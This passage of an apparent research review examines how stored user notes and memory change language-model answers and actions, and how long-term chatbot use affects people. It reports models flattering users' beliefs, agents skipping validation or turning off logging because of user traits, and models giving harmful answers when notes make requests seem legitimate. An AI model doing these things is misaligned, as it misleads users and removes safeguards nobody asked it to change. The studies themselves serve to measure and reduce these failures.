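*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) expresses this comparison in terms of probability. For a question x, an answer y and an accumulated context c, a belief shift is the change

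p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

where ∅ stands for an empty context. Putting an action, such as the use of a tool, in place of y gives the corresponding shift in behaviour. In an invented example, a model recommends closing a city centre to cars in 60 out of 100 runs with no context, and in 85 out of 100 when its notes mention that the user cycles to work. The shift is 25 percentage points. The definition covers attempts to persuade the model, and also context that builds up through ordinary work such as reading or research.

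Stored user information should sometimes change a model's answer. For example, an answer about birthday cakes should change if the user's daughter is allergic to nuts. Each experiment therefore needs a rule for which requests the information should not affect, and a poor rule makes the experiment's failure rate less meaningful.

### Notes that leak into unrelated answers

Cross-domain leakage occurs when stored information about a user affects an answer to which it is irrelevant. For example, if a user's notes mention that she failed her school exams and she asks what a cholesterol reading means, the assistant might tell her not to see the result as another test she has failed.

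*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 items, each of which combined a request with 4 to 16 notes about an imaginary user. In 200 items, some notes came from an unrelated part of the user's life. Another 200 tested for sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user when an independent answer is called for. The last 100 required the model to use a note to answer well, so a model that ignored all notes would fail them.

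| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use a relevant note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 86.0% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Median of all 18 | 53.0% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

Pulipaka and colleagues searched for items that cause failures, so these rates don't estimate how often assistants fail in everyday use. Their program generated notes and a request, tried them on three models, and had another model score how badly the answers failed. It then varied the highest-scoring combinations. The researchers tested the top-scoring results on three further models, and people checked every item for realism.

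The scoring also raises the rates for leakage and sycophancy. Each model answered these items three times and failed an item if any answer was bad. A model that failed 53% of the items might therefore have given bad answers only 18% of the time.

Comparisons within the benchmark are more informative. Randomly swapping notes between items reduced leakage by a factor of 2 to 12, so the failures depended on which notes were paired with which requests. Notes about education affected answers about health most often. GPT-4o had little leakage, but it also failed to use a relevant note in 53% of cases, so it may have seemed safe partly because it made little use of notes at all. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on both measures, which shows that a model can use relevant notes without using irrelevant ones nearly as often.

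A provider could reduce leakage by showing the model fewer notes or by arranging them better. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, kept every note but sorted them under headings such as "Health" and "Finance". In the best version, the model sorting the notes could add its own headings, such as "Family". Leakage fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points across seven models, including a fall from 69.0% to 55.0% for DeepSeek V3.2.

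| Remedy | Leakage | Failure to use a relevant note |
|---|---|---|
| Notes sorted under flexible headings (Hannoon and colleagues) | Down 8.8 points | 23.3% → 20.7% |
| Only notes with a similarity score above 0.5 (Hannoon and colleagues) | 56.2% → 24.4% | 23.3% → 71.3% |
| Only notes with a similarity score above 0.6 (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 50% → 0% | 20% → 97% |
| A separate language model selects the notes (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 50% → 31% | 19% → 27% |

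Sorting the notes was the only remedy in the table that did not reduce useful personalisation, but most of the leakage remained. Sorting worked less well for notes that belonged under more than one heading. No item had more than 16 notes, far fewer than an assistant might collect over several years. The strict similarity cut-off removed all the leakage, mainly because it removed nearly all the notes. A cut-off would also exclude the job interview note in the earlier lunch example.

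In *Beyond Similarity*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to adjust the similarity scores, using 1,640 artificial examples that each paired a request with one suitable and one unsuitable note. They tested it with GPT-4o-mini on OpenClaw, a personal agent that stores notes as files and can use tools. Leakage fell from 27.0% to 3.5%, while the score on a general test of long-term memory rose from 38.9 to 40.8. This is a much better trade than a fixed cut-off, at least for the kinds of memory the test covers.

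### Agreement with what the user believes

Notes about a user's beliefs are harder to handle than irrelevant notes because they often concern the same subject as the request. For instance, if a user's notes say she believes index funds are a swindle and she asks for an overview of ways to save for retirement, an assistant that leaves out index funds has adapted to her but given a worse answer. The sycophancy items in PersistBench similarly pair a neutral request with notes that contain a belief, a claim to expertise or something about the user's identity.

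Hannoon and colleagues found that sorting the notes hardly helped here, with average sycophancy falling only from 96.5% to about 95%. A heading can show that a note concerns money, but not whether the user is right.

PersistBench can't distinguish well between most models because their failure rates are so close to 100%, and some of their sycophancy would occur without notes. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the notes add by running the benchmark's items with no memory and then with four systems that retrieve notes. GPT-5.1's failure rate rose from 2.5% to between 7.5% and 8.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 19.5% to between 37.0% and 42.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 20.0% to between 35.5% and 43.5%. Gemini 3 Pro failed every item in the original benchmark, but Zhang and colleagues used a different judge and supplied only retrieved notes, so the absolute rates depend heavily on how researchers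 run the test. The finding that notes made sycophancy two or three times as common is more reliable.

A provider also needs to know which kind of stored information changes a model's behaviour. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds, a user profile and a memory of earlier conversations, with a set of tests called PRISK. The profile listed ten attributes, such as age, profession, health and preferences. The earlier conversations were related to the question but contained nothing that helped to answer it. Thirteen models answered with neither, with the profile alone, with the memory alone and with both.

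PRISK's scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. With both kinds of information, the average score fell from 100 to 54 for avoiding irrelevant personal references, from 87 to 25 for resisting sycophancy, and from 81 to 40 for the number of useful options in an answer. Wang and colleagues report these changes as an average "degradation" of 45.9%, 61.7% and 41.7%. These figures are differences in percentage points, so 61.7% is not the share of answers that became sycophantic.

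The profile did more harm than memory. GPT-5.4's score for resisting sycophancy was 76.2 with no user information, 72.9 with memory and 10.3 with a profile. A statistical analysis across conditions also found a larger effect for the profile on all three measures. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the model always received the profile, while a separate step decided whether a question needed any memory. Some of the difference may reflect how often each kind of information reached the model.

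Wang and colleagues also reversed the preference in the profile, and the model's answer switched to the opposite side in 94.8% of cases. This is strong evidence that the stated preference was driving these answers, since a general tendency to become more agreeable when given any profile wouldn't produce such consistent reversals. The profiles and conversations were largely artificial, but Wang and colleagues cite a study with real users in which context also often increased sycophancy.

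### Answers that leave out useful options

The third PRISK measure concerns what a personalised answer omits. Wang and colleagues combined 50 imaginary users with 100 requests for advice and collected the options that the models suggested. They then had a language model identify which options would be useful to each user, and people checked a sample of its choices. The score for an answer is

useful-item recall = useful options in the answer / all options useful to that user

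If 20 options would be useful, GPT-5.4 would include an average of about 17 without user information (87.4%) and seven with a profile and memory (35.1%). The omissions also varied with attributes such as gender, age and physical health. A user might therefore never learn of an option that would suit her because the model associated it with another kind of person.

A shorter answer can still be better, since people want a personal assistant to do some of the choosing for them. Seven well-chosen suggestions may help more than seventeen. Wang and colleagues found that people's ratings of usefulness did not closely follow the measured changes, and they accept that some of the behaviour may be desirable in some products. For example, users of a companion app may welcome replies that adapt to their mood, though this is out of place in a factual answer.

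Asking the model to reflect before answering largely fixed the simplest of these problems. The model first considered whether it needed the profile and memory for the request, then wrote its answer. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant references rose from 15.6 to 91.0, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 21.5 to 81.0. The other two measures improved much less. GPT-5.4 mini's useful-item recall rose from 39.1 to 45.4, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for resisting sycophancy rose from 14.9 to 34.0. Without user information, these scores were 86.5 and 99.8 respectively.

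The difference makes sense because a model can detect an irrelevant mention of a user's divorce in an answer about arithmetic much more easily than it can detect an option missing from its answer. Reflection also adds a step to each request, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether it made models ignore notes they should have used.

### Changes in reasoning and actions

A model can give two people much the same advice for different reasons. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in answers to 422 questions about careers, ethics, money and similar subjects. None of the questions had a single correct answer, and reviewers had agreed that the answer shouldn't depend on who was asking. Before each question, the researchers added a personal detail from one of ten categories, including age, occupation and disability.

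A language model labelled each step of the written reasoning with the kind of value it appealed to, such as preventing harm or getting a task done. The drift score measures how much the sequence of labels differs with and without the personal detail. For example, if the steps are "protective, practical, social" without the detail and "personal, practical, social" with it, one of the three steps differs, so the score is 1/3. The actual method also allows for sequences in which a step is stretched over several positions.

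Reasoning varies from run to run anyway, so Fang and colleagues included two controls. Meaningless additions, such as extra punctuation, did not raise drift significantly above its usual level. Disclosures of major events, such as a bereavement or serious illness, raised it by 77.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The effects of the ten personal categories fell between those of the two controls. Across four models, they ranged from about 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations of the ordinary variation. If drift scores follow a bell curve, the average score with a personal detail would exceed about 64% of ordinary scores at the lower end and 84% at the upper end. Transgender status and disability usually had some of the largest effects.

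The questions were chosen so that the personal details were irrelevant, and human raters found the affected answers less helpful and less focused. Changes in the model's written reasoning are therefore a useful warning sign, especially when they are larger for some groups of users than for others. However, not every change is harmful, and the written reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer.

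Fang and colleagues also trained three small models to keep their reasoning stable. The most effective method for Qwen3-4B lowered its drift score from 0.242 to 0.204 and raised its helpfulness from 2.50 to 2.79 on a five-point scale. However, the model strictly followed instructions in only 46.8% of tests, down from 52.9%. With another method, Phi-4-mini drifted less and scored higher for helpfulness, but human raters found that irrelevant details distracted it more often. No method worked best for all three models, and the researchers did not test any on a large model.

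When an assistant can use tools, stored notes can affect what it does as well as what it writes. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 105 tasks in which a user's personal trait, such as impatience, might lead an agent to change a safety setting, for example by skipping a validation step or turning off logging. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 22.9% of the tasks without memory and between 77.1% and 91.4% with it. GPT-5.1's failure rate rose less, from 28.6% to between 37.1% and 48.6%. (The paper's introduction gives an average failure rate of 5.1% without memory, but the six models in its results average 38.6%.) This kind of generalisation could be harmful, because a user who dislikes long replies hasn't asked the agent to skip a backup.

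### Harmless notes and harmful requests

Stored information can also make a model more willing to help with something dangerous. For example, a model that would normally refuse to explain how to start a fire that is hard to control may treat the request as a question about campfires if its notes accurately record that the user enjoys camping. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this intent legitimation. It can happen even when the notes contain no instructions to break rules and nobody wrote them with bad intentions.

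The PS-Bench benchmark measures how stored user information changes a model's responses to harmful requests. It combines the conversation histories of ten fictional people with harmful requests from existing safety tests. Five memory systems each retrieved three notes for every request. A comparison run used the same prompt with no information about the user.

GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5% of the requests without memory and to between 24.5% and 29.3% with it, depending on the memory system. The other four models also became less safe. Guo and colleagues report increases of 15.8% to 243.7%, each relative to the model's rate without memory. The smallest was GPT-4o-mini's, from 23.1% to 26.8% with one system, and the largest was DeepSeek-V3.2's, from 9.0% to 30.9% with another.

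To check whether the increase came just from having more text in the prompt, the researchers added harmless conversations on one theme at a time, such as depression or money troubles, and left the requests unchanged. GPT-4o's harmful answers increased mainly when the theme matched the request, such as money troubles with requests about financial crime. For other requests, they stayed about the same or decreased. The relevance of the notes therefore seems to matter more than their quantity.

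The Bayesian account of learning from context would predict this. Suppose a model starts with even odds that a request is innocent, and a note about camping is four times as likely to appear if the request is innocent as if it is not. The probability of innocence then rises to 80%. This inference about the user may be correct, but it is a mistake to let it decide the answer when the requested information would be dangerous in anyone's hands, including those of the one user in five whose request is not innocent.

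Measurements inside Qwen3-8B fit this explanation. Without notes, the model's internal representations of harmful requests were close to those of other clearly harmful requests. Adding notes moved them towards those of harmless requests. Guo and colleagues did not alter the representations to see whether the answers changed, so this evidence is only correlational.

They also rewrote the requests as each fictional person might have phrased them. Without memory, the rewritten requests were about as likely to get a harmful answer as the originals, but with memory they were much more likely to get one. The effect was largest for a character who had lost people close to her and relied on the assistant for emotional support, and smallest for one who mostly discussed his daily routine. An average across users can therefore hide a much greater risk to some of them.

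GPT-4o dates from 2024, and none of the five models in PS-Bench is a current flagship. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on some newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no harmful answers without memory, but with memory GPT-5.1 gave them for 11.2–14.0% of requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 17.5–22.0%. Better safety training had apparently removed the failures that appear with an empty context, but not those that depend on stored notes. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a malicious user could plant misleading notes through ordinary conversation.

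Guo and colleagues tested a remedy on GPT-4o-mini, which gave harmful answers to 23.1% of requests when it had no memory. They had the agent identify notes that might make a request seem legitimate, then reminded the model not to use those notes as a justification. The notes stayed in the context.

| Memory system | Harmful answers | Score for recalling facts about the user |
|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 28.7% → 19.6% | 44.2 → 44.9 |
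| MemU | 28.5% → 19.4% | 34.7 → 34.1 |
| A-Mem | 29.7% → 24.1% | 30.0 → 24.4 |

With MemOS and MemU, the reminder made the model safer than it had been without memory and barely reduced recall. With A-Mem, safety improved less and recall fell by nearly a fifth. Guo and colleagues suggest that the format of the notes may explain the difference. A provider would have to test the reminder with its own memory system before relying on it.

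### Notes that an agent writes for itself

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied either the notes or the conversations behind them. In a real product, the assistant also decides what to write down, and it can record a passing opinion as a lasting instruction. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, using the PASB benchmark.

In one of its tasks, a user who advises people on tidying their homes claims that throwing things away is never right. She prefers to catalogue and keep everything, which she calls "Sentimental Archiving". In a new chat, without mentioning the method, she asks for a guide for clients who need to clear a cluttered room. If the guide still tells clients to catalogue every item, the agent has relied on a doubtful claim from the earlier chat.

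PASB has 1,600 tasks of this kind. Each has a first chat with five user messages and a second with three questions. Only notes the agent chose to write can carry information between the two chats. Mao and colleagues ran 16 models on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes-Agent. Another language model judged whether the later answers sided with the claim, used it in their reasoning, treated it as fact or extended it further. The main failure rate is an average of these four measures.

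When the agent had saved the claim, the failure rate was 68.1%, compared with 35.6% when it hadn't. The second figure isn't zero because models can side with a claim they have never seen. A saved claim also affected answers on other subjects, where the failure rate was 43.4% with a saved note and 17.8% without. In 38.8% of runs, the note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, for example by recording an opinion as a settled part of her philosophy. In 25.0%, the note left out that the claim came from the user.

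The agents decided for themselves when to save, so the difference between 68.1% and 35.6% doesn't measure the effect of saving. A model that readily agrees with users may save more of their claims and also be more likely to side with them later. Persuasive claims may also be more likely both to be saved and to sway the model later. Comparing runs of the same task reduces the gap from 32.5 to 28.4 percentage points, and comparing runs of the same model on the same agent system reduces it to 25.3. These comparisons rule out some alternative explanations, but the runs that saved a claim may still differ from the others in unmeasured ways.

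Changing the notes tests causation better. Mao and colleagues did this with MiniMax-M3 only. On Hermes-Agent, the model saved the claim in 22.8% of runs. Its failure rate was 35.3% overall and 30.0% in runs without a saved claim, which implies a rate of about 53% in runs with one. If the notes caused that whole difference, cancelling their effect should reduce the overall rate by 5.3 points.

In the experiment, the user sent two messages asking the agent to correct or delete the note before the second chat began. The overall failure rate fell to 29.9%, almost exactly as predicted. On OpenClaw, it fell from 36.5% to 30.9%, slightly below the 32.6% for runs without a saved claim. This is good evidence that the content of the notes affects later answers.

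This doesn't cleanly measure the size of the effect, because about three quarters of the saved claims were still somewhere in the notes after editing, some possibly with a correction beside them. The request could also have prompted agents to write a new warning in runs where they had saved nothing, which would lower the failure rate for a different reason.

Taking back the claim in conversation, without asking for a change to the notes, helped less. On questions in the same field as the claim, the failure rate on Hermes-Agent fell from 36.3% to 33.6%, and to 30.3% when the user asked for the note to be edited. The user disowned the claim in both cases, so the comparison supports the view that the notes themselves matter. Telling an assistant "I was wrong about that" may therefore not be enough to undo what it has written down.

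Two other remedies worked at least as well as editing. An instruction to treat every note as unverified lowered the failure rate on the same questions to 27.8%. A strong warning against saving such claims, given before the first chat, reduced the share of Hermes-Agent runs that saved one from 22.8% to 14.2%, and the overall failure rate from 35.3% to 29.3%. If each saved claim raises the chance of failure by about 23 percentage points, the fall in saving can account for only about 2 of those 6 points, so the warning must also have had some other effect. It may have changed the wording of the remaining notes, which were less likely to present the claim as an established fact. A milder warning lowered the failure rate only to 33.6%.

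### Newer models and the cost of saving less

Newer models generally did better on PASB, but the gains varied. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a failure rate of 70.8% on Hermes-Agent and 53.5% on OpenClaw, compared with 15.2% and 12.7% for its successor, GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol also saved fewer of the claims (20.0% compared with 58.9% on Hermes-Agent, and 10.1% compared with 18.4% on OpenClaw). MiniMax-M3 improved on its predecessor by about 40 percentage points on OpenClaw but only 2 on Hermes-Agent, and GLM-5.3 did slightly worse than GLM-5.1 on OpenClaw.

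Saved notes remained a problem for these newer models. Across the latest models from OpenAI, MiniMax, Z.ai and DeepSeek, the failure rate was 40.8% with a saved claim and 16.8% without, compared with 75.9% and 47.3% for the previous generation. Mao and colleagues emphasise that the ratio between the two rates grew from 1.6 to 2.4, but the difference shrank from 28.6 to 24.0 percentage points, so a saved claim does slightly less harm than before. The ratio rose mainly because newer models rarely side with a claim that they haven't saved. Much of the remaining risk therefore comes from the claims they save.

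Mao and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how much useful personalisation would remain under stricter limits on what an agent can save. The same user also mentions that she attends a typewriter repair café, researches her family history and likes film scores while she works. If stricter limits stopped an agent from saving her views on clutter, it might also stop saving these details, and she would have to repeat them in every new chat.

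## Studies with people who used an assistant for days or weeks

The tests with imaginary users show how notes change a model's answers, but not how months of such answers affect a person or whether real chat histories change a model's answers in the same way.

### Real chat histories and one-sided advice

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected the chat histories of 38 students at American colleges. The students sent their ordinary queries to GPT-4.1 Mini in one continuous chat for two weeks. They averaged 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens per student, on subjects from budgeting to car repairs.

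The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, where members had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. In one, a traveller whose flight is cancelled goes to a hotel and leaves a friend who has no visa at the airport for 17 hours. An answer counted as "agreement sycophancy" if it didn't suggest that the asker had done anything wrong.

Each model answered with no context, with unrelated artificial chats, with a student's own history, and with a memory profile. The profile, which a model had extracted from the history, described the student's personality in at most 20 sentences.

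| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with unrelated chats | Change with the student's history | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 points | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | not significant | not significant | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 points | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | −9 points | not significant | not significant |
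| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 points | +25 points | not significant |

The paper reports these changes as percentages, but they are differences in percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate therefore rose from 30% to roughly 75%, not to 43.5%. The regression figures describe students who were neither men nor liberals, but averaging the published coefficients over all 38 students leads to the same conclusion, with increases of about 42, 33 and 15 points for the three models that memory profiles affected.

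Surprisingly, a profile of 20 sentences had a much larger effect on these models than the whole history it came from. One likely reason is that the profile came with an instruction to answer based on the user's personality, while the raw history did not. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the information itself. In support of this, they found no significant link between sycophancy and how accurately the model had understood the student's personality in the two models they could check. Giving a model the same instruction with another student's profile would test this more directly.

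The baseline rates are imperfect measures of error. Some of the rewritten conflicts are debatable, such as whether it is wrong to ask a friend to wear a hairnet after finding hair in her cooking. The judge, GPT-4o, also agreed with the majority of human annotators only 81.5% of the time. Changes from the baseline are more informative, because a student's personality has little bearing on who was right in a stranger's argument.

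In a separate test of political perspective, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each proposed government policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's history. The students rated how closely each proposal matched their own views on a scale from 1 to 4. Adding the history made no significant difference on average. But the models had also guessed each student's politics, and proposals matched the student's views more closely when the student considered the guess accurate. When the student rated the guess "very accurate", the proposal's rating was higher than when the model made no guess, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.25 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

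This seems reasonable, since a model can't mirror views it hasn't worked out. But the researchers didn't control how much each student revealed, and the same students rated both the guesses and the proposals. A student inclined to see their own views in a model's answers might have rated both highly.

The study included only 38 people, all students, so it provides little evidence about differences between types of user or about people who aren't students. But the increases for Gemini and Claude are too large to be due to chance. A bigger limitation is that the researchers built their own memory profiles, and commercial products may store and present information differently. The students also never received this advice about their own conflicts. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites other experiments in which sycophantic advice reduced people's intention to behave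 considerately in a conflict, so the effect could matter outside the chat.

### Loneliness, dependence and the amount of use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials of prolonged use, run by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, but did not randomise how long people used ChatGPT.

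The best-known result, that heavier users ended up lonelier, is therefore only a correlation. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day also socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. The analysis adjusted for how lonely and sociable they were at the start, but an event during the month could still explain the pattern. After a break-up, for example, a person may be lonelier and also have more evenings free to talk to a chatbot.

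Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole group. The study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, caused these changes.

The randomised comparisons are stronger evidence. At the same amount of daily use, people assigned to a voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those assigned to text. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. However, the assigned format also changed how long people talked, from an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the engaging voice, so adjusting for time spent can undo some of the benefit of randomisation. People who talk for six minutes a day by text may be keener on chatbots than those who talk that long with the engaging voice, for whom six minutes is about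 average.

Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about very heavy users, who may matter most. In a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues analysed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues.

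A later trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, assigned at random. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile. That group also met more people in person and felt better supported. There was no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

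Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and 8% of those in the 14-day group who described their social lives said they had turned to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. This suggests that an assistant can displace human contact without acting as a companion. The effect of the break did not depend on how much time people normally spent with AI each day, but people with older accounts benefited more. An older account may hold more memories, but its owner may also have built more habits around the assistant, and the trial can't separate these two explanations.

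The participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. The difference was still present two weeks after the break, at 0.16 standard deviations, but only 442 people completed that survey.

Giving people a chatbot does not necessarily have the opposite effect of taking one away. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. These participants were adding a new activity to their day, whereas the ChatGPT users had to find another way to do things they already did.

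Longer studies exist, but they do not use random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and again about a year later. It reports that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through less contact with people. Only 439 users returned for the second survey. The analysis includes a correction for this, but those who returned may still differ from those who did not.

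### Trials that randomised memory

None of these trials varied what the assistant remembered, but Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to Llama 3.1 70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half got a version that received summaries of their earlier conversations and an instruction to use them. The other half got a version with no memory of earlier conversations.

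When asked whether the AI seemed to remember them, people whose AI had memory gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for those whose AI did not. Yet memory had no significant effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the model, or on their emotional and social health. It did move their view of the AI about 3 points from "tool" towards "friend" on a 100-point scale, and it raised their impression that AI is conscious by 4.5 points.

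The model's manner mattered more. The researchers made it warmer or colder by adding a vector to its internal state, much as Todd and colleagues did with function vectors. The warm, relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had personal experiences. At first, people found them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions, but by the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points. People also became sadder each week about the conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. A month of use did not measurably improve their health.

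Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" the AI more while "liking" it less. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one. Attachment was greatest when the model's warmth was at half the maximum strength. By their measure, the median model released in 2025 was not far from that point, at 0.28 on the same scale.

The weak effect of memory in this trial doesn't contradict Jain and colleagues' results, because users' ratings may not show whether advice is one-sided. In automated tests, the sycophancy of the same Llama model rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest (both slightly beyond the settings that participants used), but participants rated the warm and cold versions as equally helpful. Memory of earlier conversations may also have added little for the half of participants who had to discuss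 government policy.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people seek relationship advice from an AI model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model received summaries of earlier sessions for one group, a description based on a survey the person had completed beforehand for another, and neither for a third. How competent, useful and close people found the AI depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, but the groups differed in how they shared information and sought advice.

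The first of these findings is a reason for caution about studies that only track users over time. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) found that average helpfulness ratings for a companion agent that remembered earlier sessions rose from 4.94 in the first week of a 14-day study to 5.14 in the second. Memory may have helped, but so may practice, since users also learned how the agent responded and wrote less each time. Akbulut and colleagues avoided this problem by using a control group, but they designed their trial to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations or more and could have missed smaller ones.

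### Persuasion with personal information

An assistant with information about what matters to a user could choose the arguments most likely to change her mind. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested this in online debates with 820 participants (*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, 2024). When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent agreed with it more after the debate were 81.7% higher than in debates between two people.

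The 81.7% figure is an increase in odds, so if 40% of people move towards a human opponent's position, the same increase would bring the share to about 55%, not 73%. The comparison is also with human debaters, so it combines the effect of personal information with any general advantage GPT-4 has in an argument. Without personal information, GPT-4 still did better than the human debaters, but not significantly (p = 0.31). A significant result in only one condition doesn't establish that the two conditions differ. To measure what the personal information added, we need to directly compare GPT-4 with and without it.

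*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared AI systems on a much larger scale, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its prompt made it up to 27% more persuasive. Personalisation had a smaller effect than either. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, the personalised versions used people's demographic details or initial opinions, and the effect was small whether the researchers put this information in the prompt or used it in training.

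The two results are compatible because Salvi and colleagues asked whether a personalised AI could beat a person, while Hackenburg and colleagues asked which changes make an AI more persuasive. A model that is already good at producing relevant facts may beat most human debaters and become only slightly more persuasive when given its opponent's age or politics. The percentages aren't comparable, since one is a change in odds and the others are relative increases in persuasive effect.

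The kind of personal information may matter too. A message matched to someone's personality uses more specific information than one matched to their age group. Akbulut and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, in which ChatGPT wrote advertisements, political appeals and health messages to suit people's psychological profiles. These messages influenced people more than messages that weren't personalised, including in how much they were willing to pay or donate.

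None of these studies gave the model months of conversation with the person it was trying to persuade. An assistant with that record might know which arguments had worked on her before, and she might trust it more than she would trust a stranger in a debate. The small effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' study therefore doesn't establish a limit on what long-term memory could do. Their results suggest that a developer's choices in training and prompting deserve at least as much attention. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

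### Benefits to users

The clearest benefit of memory in these studies is that the assistant feels more personal. In a field study of a chatbot for managing stress, *MEM-STRESS* (2026) compared a version whose memory drew on data from a wearable device with a control version. In their comments, only people who used the memory version praised the memory or the use of their data. Another kind of praise, which didn't have to mention either, came from 40.7% of that group and 14.3% of the control group. One person in the memory group wrote that the chatbot "didnt need me to explain too much about how I am feeling." But the two groups rated its recommendations about the same. Both also wanted it to remember more of their earlier conversations, so the study tested a particular kind of memory, not the kind most assistants have.

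Similarly, *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) cites a systematic review of health chatbots which found that personalisation improved users' satisfaction and engagement. A patient who stays engaged may be more likely to follow a treatment, but satisfied and engaged users are not necessarily healthier, just as a student can enjoy a personalised tutor without learning more.

Akbulut and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Kirk and colleagues that compared personalisation through the weights with personalisation through the context. People preferred responses from models fine-tuned on users' preference data to both unpersonalised responses and responses from models given user information in the prompt. This suggests that fine-tuning is better for producing responses people like, but the trial of warm and cold models showed that what people like at first may not be what they value a month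 later.

The deactivation trial provides a little indirect evidence about work. People who gave up AI for two weeks did not spend significantly more or less time working. The trial measured hours, not output, so they may have got less done in that time. Two weeks after the break ended, they felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the control group. These results are a reason to measure the work itself instead of asking people how productive they feel, though they don't show that AI is useless at work.

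### What a trial of memory would need

Kirk and colleagues' trial comes closest to isolating the effect of memory over repeated use, because it assigned memory at random. But the models with memory were also instructed to use it, so the trial measured the combined effect of the memory and the instruction. Akbulut and colleagues likewise told their personalised models how to tailor their answers. Both trials mainly measured how people felt about the AI and about themselves. Their main results don't show whether remembering a user led to better decisions or better work.

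A trial could test the effect of keeping notes between conversations by giving everyone the same model and instructions and randomly assigning whether notes carried over. In a third group, the model could use notes for facts, such as an allergy, but not for opinions. People would choose their own tasks, since the notes may be irrelevant to an assigned topic. The trial would also need to last for months, because notes that help after a week may be full of outdated details after a year.

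The researchers should measure some outcomes that don't depend on users' opinions of the assistant. For students, these could be marks in an exam taken without the assistant, and for patients, blood pressure or missed doses. To check for sycophancy, the researchers could use Jain and colleagues' method at regular intervals, asking the model a fixed set of questions with and without each person's notes.

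Such a trial would have to be large. For a simple comparison of two groups, with the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

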